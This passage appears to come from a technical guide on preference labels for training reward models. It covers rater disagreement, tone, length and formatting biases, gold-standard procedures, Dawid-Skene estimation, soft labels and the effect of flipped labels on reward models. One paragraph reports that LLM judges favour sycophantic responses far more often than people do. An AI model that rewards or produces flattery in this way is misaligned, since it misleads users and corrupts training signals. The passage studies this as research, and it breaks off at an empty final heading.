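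On questions of value, the choice of raters can determine the label even if nobody makes a mistake. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about Bumiputera privileges, which favour Malays and indigenous groups. Overall, 49% of respondents supported the privileges and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. The survey didn't collect preference labels, but if raters judged responses along the same lines, a panel of five young Malays would have a majority for the privileges about 87% of the time, and a panel of five young East Malaysians would have a majority for equal treatment about 76% of the time.

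Chua and colleagues cite two studies of annotation. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) showed that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the demographic make-up of the raters changed how trained models behaved. Chua and colleagues add that recruiting a diverse panel doesn't solve the problem if the developer then averages away its disagreements. Their own study can't measure differences between groups because it had only 20 participants and assigned them to prompts at random.

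A developer can test for a group difference by giving the same pairs to several people from each group and comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them. The difference matters only if people agree noticeably more with members of their own group than with members of other groups.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Raters can also agree because the same irrelevant feature influences all of them. A confident tone is the best-documented example. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then checked the responses for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused to answer.

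| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Authors found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% of responses |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the confident responses, while the authors found the most there. The two groups' error rates differed by 22 percentage points for confident responses and 5 for cautious ones. The authors labeled only about 50 to 60 responses per tone, so the difference between these gaps is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32 points. The authors also knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their labels.

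The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but their pay rate implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses, which leaves little time to look things up. Hosking and colleagues combined several crowdworkers' judgments of each response, so adding raters didn't solve the problem.

These judgments were about errors rather than preferences, but in the same study, separate raters gave higher quality scores to responses that seemed more assertive (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, because good responses may also sound more confident. In another experiment, factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did. A rater who misses an error, or notices it and gives it little weight, will favour the more confident response.

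When raters had checked a response for specific errors first, their overall scores matched the errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues present this as a priming effect, but developers who want overall scores to reflect accuracy could use it deliberately.

#### Length

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer responses up to the point where they became repetitive. Length can also affect whether people notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants answered questions after seeing a language model's response. When the response was wrong, they had an estimated 54% chance of answering correctly if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. This suggests that shortening responses alone won't prevent missed errors, though the study didn't use a preference task.

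#### Formatting and style

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest recent study of formatting. It analysed about 137,000 votes in French from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. It estimated how often responses with a given feature won, after accounting for which models had written them. The figures below are for a difference of one standard deviation in that feature between two otherwise evenly matched responses.

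| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length, before adjusting for vocabulary and sentence structure | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | 6.8% | 51.6% |
| More lists | 1.7%, not significant | 50.4% |

Effects this small barely change how often voters agree. If bold text raises each voter's chance of choosing a response from 50% to 52.6%, two voters agree 50.1% of the time instead of 50%. But a model that uses bold text in every response gets the advantage in every comparison, so the effect doesn't average out. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from third place to 24th, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

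It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better, because bold text may help readers find the answer and a longer response may be more complete. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted rankings with external benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

Other features matter less to people than one might expect. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred responses in several public datasets were about 4% less human-like in tone on its measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose responses altered to be more sycophantic only about half the time, while LLM judges chose them 75–85% of the time. A developer therefore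 shouldn't assume that people share every bias found in LLM judges.

#### Position on the screen

The evidence suggests that the position of a response has little effect on human verdicts. On Compar:IA, the first response won 49.94% of votes. That average could hide individual habits, because voters who favour the left could cancel out voters who favour the right. But *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and the human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average.

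*HelpSteer2-Preference* found that raters preferred the second response by 5.1 percentage points. Raters may have remembered it better, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev could separate these explanations in their own data because their raters also scored each response on its own. Those raters chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they also gave the first responses somewhat higher individual scores, so the first responses were probably better.

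A developer can test the effect of any of these features by writing two versions of the same response, such as one plain and one with bold text, and randomly choosing which version each rater compares with a third response. The content has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure when changing the tone. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, the responses also became shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

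### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers who treat disagreement as noise usually take a majority vote or drop divided pairs. The best argument for this is that raters make many mistakes, and a dataset that keeps every vote as a valid perspective keeps the mistakes too. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters also split badly on mostly different pairs when the format changed, which is hard to explain if the splits reflect firm differences in values. Finally, a chatbot has to give some answer, and Zhang and colleagues' more elaborate reward model was no better at predicting which answer people would prefer.

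Higher agreement after filtering is weaker evidence about why raters disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised their weighted kappa for direct comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72 by removing the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements, but removing those pairs would have raised agreement whatever caused the disagreements.

The case for keeping disagreement is that majority voting repeatedly overrules the same people. Suppose 60% of users want short explanations and 40% want long ones. A panel of five raters drawn at random from these users will favour the short explanation 68% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so 85% of the time. Adding raters makes it more likely that a model trained on the majority labels will give everyone short explanations. A developer would want this effect if the question were factual and the 60% were right.

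What disagreement means therefore depends mainly on whether the question has a right answer. Disagreement is mostly noise when raters judge facts, calculations, code or whether a response followed an explicit instruction. The majority can still be wrong on these questions, as the experiment with confident responses shows, so a developer should have specialists check a sample of the pairs on which raters agreed.

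Disagreement about taste is information about what different users want, and a developer might use it to offer a setting for length or tone instead of one style for everybody. If raters split because a prompt is ambiguous, their disagreement may mean the model should ask the user a question. If both responses are acceptable, making raters pick a winner teaches the model a distinction they don't care about.

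Disagreements about values are harder to handle, because the developer can't always give each user the response they prefer. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot should list ways to discipline a pet physically, their disagreement matters, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. The developer has to choose a policy and should say so, rather than present a narrow majority as the preference of all users.

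Some pairs combine both kinds of disagreement. Raters may agree that a response contains a mistake but differ on how much it matters, which is partly a question of taste or values.

Storing each rater's vote takes very little space and preserves information that a majority label loses. A developer who later decides that a disagreement was noise can still take the majority.

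## Producing a stable gold standard

Even developers who store every vote need some labels to treat as correct. They use these labels, called the gold standard, to score models, test new raters and sometimes guide programs that label more data. A gold standard is stable if a second team, following the same instructions with different raters, would produce nearly the same labels.

### The procedure

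| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Pilot the guideline on a small, varied sample | Instructions that raters read differently, and missing options such as a tie |
| Train raters and test them on items with known answers | People who misunderstand the guideline or lack the necessary knowledge |
| Have several raters label each item separately | One person's slips and leanings |
| Measure agreement | Criteria and kinds of prompt that raters don't treat alike |
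| Adjudicate disputed items | Errors that most raters made but one noticed |
| Revise the guideline | Disputes that recur for the same reason |
| Relabel a sample with fresh raters | Labels that depended on the old wording or on who the raters were |
| Freeze and number the version | Scores that differ only because somebody changed the labels |

NVIDIA followed many of these steps for its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters from Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The raters scored single responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

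During the project, the team clarified how the guideline applied to difficult cases, such as whether "coherence" covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. At least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI also removed the work of raters whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after these changes, and to 0.791 after the team dropped about 10% of the samples. Altogether, the team and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations they had collected.

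These figures don't show how much the clearer guideline helped, because the 0.706 also reflects a rule that kept only the three closest scores for each response. That rule raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. To separate the two effects, the developer could give fresh raters the final guideline and 200 items, and measure their agreement before dropping any scores. Comparing their majority labels with the gold standard would also test its stability. If 180 of the 200 matched, the 95% interval for the match rate would be about 85% to 93%.

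People will still find errors after the developer freezes a version. The developer should save the corrections for the next version and rescore older models on it, because a score on version 1.0 isn't comparable with a score on version 1.1.

### How much a majority vote gains

Earlier, a majority of three independent raters who were each right 70% of the time chose the better response on 78% of pairs. That figure is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

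0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

With five raters, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 83.7%

Now suppose the raters share some errors. On 20% of pairs, all of them believe the same false claim and choose the wrong response. On the other 80%, each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right on 70% of pairs overall, but adding raters helps much less.

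| Raters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared error on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |

However many raters the developer adds, accuracy in the right-hand column can't exceed 80%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth this many independent votes:

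effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together the models counted as only about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single model matched it on 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

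Human raters did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets. But Kohli's answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so an error that most people share would count as a correct answer. The human figures therefore can't measure the shared errors that matter most for a gold standard.

### More labels or more items

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Suppose the gold standard has to distinguish two models whose true accuracies differ by 10 points. If a share q of the gold labels is correct, and the errors in the labels are unrelated to the models' errors, then:

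measured difference = (2q − 1) × true difference

With single labels that are right 70% of the time, the measured difference is 4 points. With three labels per pair, the majority label is right 78.4% of the time and the measured difference is 5.7 points. Detecting a difference 1.4 times as large takes about half as many pairs, so labeling each pair three times works about as well as labeling twice as many pairs once.

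New pairs are therefore better to buy if labels are the only cost. If finding and preparing a new pair costs about as much as one label, the two plans are equally good. If it costs more, which is likely when experts write the prompts, extra labels are better. Extra labels are also worth more when individual items matter, as in a qualifying test, where a wrong label would penalise a rater who gave the right answer.

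The developer can collect fewer labels by adding raters only when the first three disagree. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one vote is right only 70% of the time. Two more raters can't overturn a unanimous vote, so adding them only for split pairs gives the same majority labels as using five raters throughout, with an average of 4.3 labels per pair instead of five. HelpSteer2 followed a similar rule with a higher threshold for calling in extra raters, and averaged 3.41.

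### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key. Their example was patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer.

If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out which labels were probably true. The Dawid-Skene method starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote, then alternates between these two calculations until the numbers settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both. With three raters, the probability of each possible true label k is proportional to:

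π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × θ₃(k)

Here π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k. Each θ is the probability that a rater would give the answer they gave if the true label were k.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal judge 100 pairs and record whether the longer (L) or shorter (S) response is better.

| Ann | Ben | Cal | Number of pairs | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | L | 40 | L |
| S | L | L | 4 | L |
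| L | S | L | 3 | L |
| L | L | S | 3 | L |
| S | S | S | 14 | S |
| S | L | S | 17 | S |
| S | S | L | 17 | S |
| L | S | S | 2 | S |

The majority labels give 50 L pairs and 50 S pairs. Against these labels, Ann is right on 92% of the L pairs and 96% of the S pairs. Ben and Cal are each right on 94% of the L pairs but only 66% of the S pairs, so they choose the longer response too often.

Now take the four pairs on which Ann chose S and the other two chose L:

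- If L is true: 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.035
- If S is true: 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.055

Dividing 0.055 by the sum of the two gives a 61% probability that S is true, so the method picks S even though the majority chose L. It then recalculates the error rates, counting each of these pairs as 61% S and 39% L and weighting the other pairs by their own probabilities. Ann's error rate on L pairs falls from 8% to about 5%, while Ben's and Cal's error rates on S pairs each rise from 34% to about 38%. The next round raises the probability of S to 78%.

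The example works because the labels record length. If they recorded only "left" and "right", with the order randomised, the method could detect a habit of choosing one side but not a habit of choosing the longer response. Developers therefore have to code the labels according to whichever habit they suspect.

#### When the method fails

The calculation assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes when applying the method to LLM judges. But Ben and Cal may have learned the same habit on the same training course. Their two votes for L would then be closer to one vote, but the method counts them as two. For Kohli's panel of nine models, Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

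If all the raters favour longer outputs, the method can treat their shared bias as accuracy. The votes alone can't rule this out, because they fit equally well if every true label is reversed and the error rates are adjusted to match. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the set of labels that agrees better with the majority, which is the wrong choice if most raters are wrong.

A trusted subset of labels can give the method a reference other than the majority. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on video and sound, has such a subset, with five independent annotations per item. Its developers fixed the labels of those items and used each annotator's errors on them as starting values. However, any bias in the trusted subset will spread to the other labels.

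The method also fails when there is no single true answer. In the earlier example, where users split 60–40 over the length of explanations, it would tend to treat the 40% as unreliable and give them even less influence than a simple majority vote does.

An extension called GLAD allows for items of different difficulty. It sets the probability of a correct label to 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1. This describes hard factual questions well, but on questions of taste GLAD would count a real difference of opinion as difficulty.

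### Settling disagreements

Raters can settle a disagreement by discussing it, or the developer can refer it to an expert or collect more votes. The three independent raters described earlier, who are each right 70% of the time, split on 63% of pairs, so the quality of the gold standard depends largely on how these disagreements are settled.

| Treatment of split pairs | Gold labels correct |
|---|---|
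| Keep the majority of three | 78.4% |
| Add two more votes | 83.7% |
| Ask an expert who is right 95% of the time | 94% |
| Ask the same expert, who adopts the majority shown in 40% of cases | 88% |

The last row shows the harm from anchoring. An expert who sees that two of three raters chose A may look for reasons to agree with them. The 40% is illustrative, but a developer can measure the real effect by showing experts the votes for a random half of the disputed pairs. Like PrivacyAlign's raters, experts should commit to a choice before seeing the votes and reasons, then revise it if these persuade them.

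HelpSteer2's reviewers faced a similar risk, since a person who checks an existing label starts from someone else's answer. A developer can test reviewers by planting some labels known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Discussion is most useful when one rater knows something the others don't. A rater who has found a wrong date can show it to the other two, whereas collecting more votes might leave that rater outvoted. Discussion also helps developers find gaps in the guideline, because raters have to explain how they read it. But the most senior or confident person may decide the result, and three people who agree after talking haven't made three independent judgments. Developers should therefore measure agreement using the votes cast before the discussion.

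Experts are well suited to judging questions of fact, code and the application of detailed rules. On questions of taste, an expert's label is just one more preference. Collecting more votes is better for these questions because it gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided, although a developer then has less reason to reduce the result to one winner.

None of these methods corrects an error that all the raters made, because nobody disputes the label. In the earlier example with a shared error, this would leave at least 20% of the gold standard wrong. Experts therefore need to see some unanimous pairs too, mixed with the disputed ones so that the experts don't know which labels somebody has questioned.

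### What filtering does to the items

Many developers drop disputed items instead of settling them. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) needed gold labels for whether a chatbot should apply a user's stored preference, such as a humorous tone, when writing to a particular recipient. The filtering raises the same issues here, even though the task isn't a choice between two responses.

They began with 49 combinations of recipient and task and kept 39. They removed, for example, negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. Three of the paper's authors then independently labelled whether each preference applied. They agreed unanimously on 94.3% of the candidates and dropped the rest, which included unusual formatting that some found readable and others too informal.

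This filtering suits a test of obvious mistakes, such as joking in a letter to a court clerk. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, applied 41% of the preferences it should have suppressed, and the filtering makes it hard to dismiss those cases as debatable. But the 41% covers clear cases in formal writing and doesn't predict how the model would handle a message to an ex-partner. The 94.3% also comes from candidates chosen for their clarity and from people who helped write the benchmark, so outsiders might agree less often.

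#### Keeping only unanimous items

Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are clear, with 90% of people preferring the same response, and half are contested, with opinion split 60 to 40. Three raters will be unanimous on 73% of the clear pairs and 28% of the contested ones. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the clear ones make up 72% of what remains instead of 50%.

The filter keeps contested pairs when all three raters agree, and the dataset records their choice as a unanimous preference. In 23% of these pairs, the raters all chose the response that most people reject.

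Filtering can also change a dataset's mix of subjects. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed more often about legal reports than about reports on the arts. If each comparison was a balanced choice between two reports, their kappas imply that a unanimity rule would keep about 63% of the legal pairs and 51% of the arts pairs.

#### Dropping outlying labels and raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, which adds direct comparisons to HelpSteer2, reports agreement at each stage of filtering. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs where those three were still far apart, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Also excluding pairs with an overall preference of zero raised it to 0.878.

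Keeping the three most similar labels can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three must give the same answer, so a developer who keeps those three will report perfect agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but it always raises measured agreement. The 0.489 figure is therefore the better guide to how well two new raters would agree.

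Dropping the dissenting labels on a pair keeps the pair in the dataset but hides the disagreement. Dropping all the labels from a rater who often disagrees with others removes that rater's view from every pair. This is reasonable if the rater is careless, but it also excludes people with consistent minority tastes, so a developer should check whether raters are consistent before removing them.

Replacing bad labels instead of discarding them avoids changing the mix of items. For *LLMAdBench*, a dataset about advertising in chatbot responses, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked raters which response showed the advertisement earlier and had them submit its text. They collected new labels for every comparison that failed either check. These checks have verifiable answers, so they catch inattention without penalising unusual preferences.

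#### Keeping soft labels

A soft label records the proportion of raters who chose each response, which keeps disputed items in the dataset and preserves the minority's votes. Training a reward model on a 60–40 soft label moves the difference between the two responses' scores toward about 0.41, at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 60% of people will choose the more popular response. Training on a label that records only the winner keeps pushing the scores apart.

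*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label on ChaosNLI. It measured how often a language model predicted the majority's answer and how far the model's predicted proportions were from the raters', on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Training | Matches the majority | Distance from raters' proportions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| Majority labels | 69.9% | 0.477 |
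| Soft labels | 73.6% | 0.192 |

Training on majority labels made the model better at naming the most common answer but worse at predicting how people were divided. Training on soft labels improved both. Giving more weight to items on which people disagreed raised accuracy further, to 76.8%.

These weren't preference labels, and few preference projects could afford 100 raters per item. With three raters, a soft label is a crude estimate, since all three will agree a quarter of the time even when the public is evenly split. The gain was much smaller on a set of emotional speech recordings, one of two emotion datasets with 5 to 12 annotations per item, where the distance was 0.580 with majority labels and 0.550 with soft ones. Soft labels also preserve careless mistakes, which look the same as minority opinions.

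### Gold standards extended by models

People can't label millions of pairs carefully, so some developers use a small human gold standard to guide models that label the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a project that started with 40 million pairs from public datasets. Its developers worked in two stages, the first with human raters and the second without them:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair in the first stage, including the type of task, how controversial it was and a guideline for judging it.
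2. People labelled some of the pairs with these notes in front of them. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The developers called these labels "gold".
3. Language models labelled other pairs after seeing similar gold examples. The developers called these labels "silver".
4. The developers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong and sent them for labelling. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.
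5. In the second stage, if the reward model preferred the same response as a pair's existing label, the pair could stay without a new label. Otherwise, language models judged it again. The developers also screened pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

They kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The best reward model they trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in their comparison. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of those labels had been wrong.

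In smaller experiments on the first round, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Another experiment compared three labeling methods for human raters. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the machine-written notes raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with search and language models raised it to 74.2. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is harder to attribute to chance.

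Because the raters used notes and language models, the "gold" labels are less independent than the name suggests. If the model-written notes gave too much weight to detail, for example, people who followed them might do the same, and the silver labels would then repeat the bias.

The second stage adds another circular step. The developers had put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so the second contained only pairs without them. When the reward model agreed with the existing label on one of these pairs, the pair could go into the training data without human review. Any bias that the reward model shared with the source of the label would pass through. A second reward model helps as a check only to the extent that its errors are different.

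Testing similar models on such labels would make them look better than they are, just as parsers scored higher on gold standards made from parser output. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that GPT-4 also determined the correct responses to some prompts in RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark for reward models, and that this favours models trained on GPT-4's labels. Skywork's developers found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are much weaker evidence than high scores from 16 unrelated models would be.

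Circularity probably doesn't explain most of Skywork's gains. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses that are clearly right or wrong, its model scored 83.4, compared with 64.4 for the earlier model that had averaged 73.8. On RewardBench, the two models differed by only 1.3 points. If the improvement came mainly from matching other language models' preferences, the larger gain would probably not be on questions with checkable answers.

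As with machine drafts, the test labels should come from people working without the machine's notes. The developers also shouldn't use the test pairs as examples or to choose between versions of the reward model.

### Stable averages and unstable labels

Split-half reliability measures whether two halves of a dataset give the same overall result. Ai and colleagues used it for LLMAdBench, in which 12 students and researchers compared versions of a chatbot response with the same advertisement in different places. Each of the 258 conversations has four possible positions for the advertisement, which make six pairs, and each pair appears with and without a "sponsored" notice. Raters answered six questions about every pair, including which version they preferred overall.

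That makes 258 × 6 × 2 × 6 = 18,576 judgments, exactly the number in the dataset, so the dataset keeps only one label for each question about each pair.

Ai and colleagues used the answers to estimate a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to 1. When the advertisement had a notice, the end of the response scored 0.364 for overall preference and the beginning scored 0.176. To test these scores, they randomly split the conversations in half, estimated the four scores in each half and calculated the correlation ρ between the two sets. Since each half had only half the data, they adjusted the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, which for two halves gives 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

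Over 100 random splits, reliability was 0.975 with the notice and 0.966 without it. A correlation of 0.95 between the halves, for example, corrects to about 0.974.

The average preferences are clearly stable, but single labels may not be. Suppose that, for every conversation, people prefer an advertisement at the end to one at the beginning 60% of the time. Half of the dataset contains 129 comparisons of these positions, so both halves would favour the end in about 98% of splits. But two people judging the same pair would agree only 52% of the time, and even the majority votes of two separate three-person panels would match only 54% of the time.

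Ai and colleagues use their reliability figures to support aggregated human judgments as the benchmark's target, though they say the figures don't set a ceiling on human performance. This use is sound for the position scores, but their main leaderboard scores models on how often they match single labels. The best model, which they trained on other labels from the dataset, matched 50.5% of labels with the notice and 55.8% without it, choosing among A, B and a tie. The model may be weak or the labels may be unstable, and only more labels on the same pairs could show which.

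The same 12 people also rated both halves of the split. A habit most of them share, such as reading only the first few lines, would appear in both halves and raise the correlation. Splitting the raters instead of the conversations would show how much the scores depend on individual raters, though it would still miss a habit that all 12 shared.

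## What label errors do to reward models and evaluations

A dataset can give stable averages even when many of its individual labels are wrong. Random errors mostly weaken what a model learns from the labels, but errors that favour one kind of response bias the model towards it.

### How random flips shrink the score gap

Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but a fault reverses 20% of the labels at random. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label survived (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%), or if the rater preferred B and the fault reversed the label (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). So 74% of the labels favour A. If P is the true preference rate and ε is the share of labels reversed, then:

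observed rate = P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate P corresponds to a gap of ln(P / (1 − P)) between the two scores. A reward model that fits the correct labels learns a gap of 2.20, and one that fits the damaged labels learns 1.05. A still wins, because the observed rate stays on the same side of 50% whenever ε is below a half:

observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 0.5)

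The table shows the effect of 20% flips on closer and clearer pairs.

| True preference rate | Observed rate | Gap from correct labels | Gap from damaged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for pairs where one output is clearly better. If 20% of labels are flipped, the gap cannot exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however obvious the choice, so the reward model can barely distinguish a better output from a far better one.

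The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so in the example it needn't fall at all, even though the gap for a 90–10 pair has halved. In practice it falls somewhat, because developers have a limited number of labels and flips make each one less informative. If 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² = 2.8 times as many labels to identify the winner of a close pair equally well.

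*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested the same idea with 300,000 simulated preference labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The predicted relation between the number of comparisons and performance still held, though less tightly. The paper suggests that the relation takes more comparisons to emerge clearly when labels are noisy.

The size of the gap between two outputs' scores matters for reinforcement learning, which usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A developer could compensate by lowering the penalty, but no single setting can correct for gaps that shrink more for some pairs than for others.

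### Wu's training experiments

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested whether people notice swapped choices and also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. He trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on each version, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

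The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average score gap shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell only slightly, but the model reversed its preference on about 11% of the test pairs compared with the version trained on the original labels. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Some reversals may be unrelated to the flipped labels, since two training runs on identical labels can also disagree.

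Under the flip formula, the gap halves when 25% of labels are flipped for very close pairs, and when about 19% are flipped for pairs that split 90–10. DeBERTa's figure is near this range, but Gemma's is above the formula's maximum for a model that fits the labels exactly. Wu suggests larger models may tolerate more errors. The Gemma estimate also depends heavily on the fitted curve, because Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%.

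Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the small-gap labels were reversed and on 23% when the large-gap labels were. If this is right, it is a problem for preference data, because raters are least consistent on close pairs.

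But the result is the opposite of what the formula suggests. Reversing a pair that splits 55–45 moves the observed rate by 10 points, while reversing one that splits 90–10 moves it by 80. A label that contradicts a clear preference also brings a larger penalty during training. Reversing every close pair is also harsher than ordinary inconsistency, because a rater who guesses on close pairs pulls them towards an even split rather than towards the opposite winner. The finding needs replication before developers rely on it.

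#### Choosing the best of several responses

Wu tested whether reward models trained on partly reversed labels lead to worse responses. He used best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored the picks with a judge, a reward model trained on the original labels. With no labels reversed, selection raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and disappeared when half were reversed.

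Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking the gap between them without changing their order would do no harm. The declining gain therefore suggests that flipping labels also disturbed the ranking. The results with no labels flipped and with half of them flipped are less informative, because the design largely determined both. The reward model trained on unflipped labels had the advantage of being judged by the same kind of model, and labels reversed half the time contain no information about which response people preferred.

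The highest score from every damaged reward model rose as N grew, including the one trained with 50% flips. This is unavoidable, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own rising scores as evidence that the responses are improving.

The experiments come from a single-author preprint, and both models are smaller than production reward models, which Wu puts at 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters. They also use one dataset, which already contained label errors. Wu estimates that 10–15% of its labels were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. That estimate seems low, because two people who each independently mislabeled 15% of pairs would agree on 74.5% of them. For agreement to fall to 63%, each would have to mislabel about 25%.

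### When errors favour one kind of response

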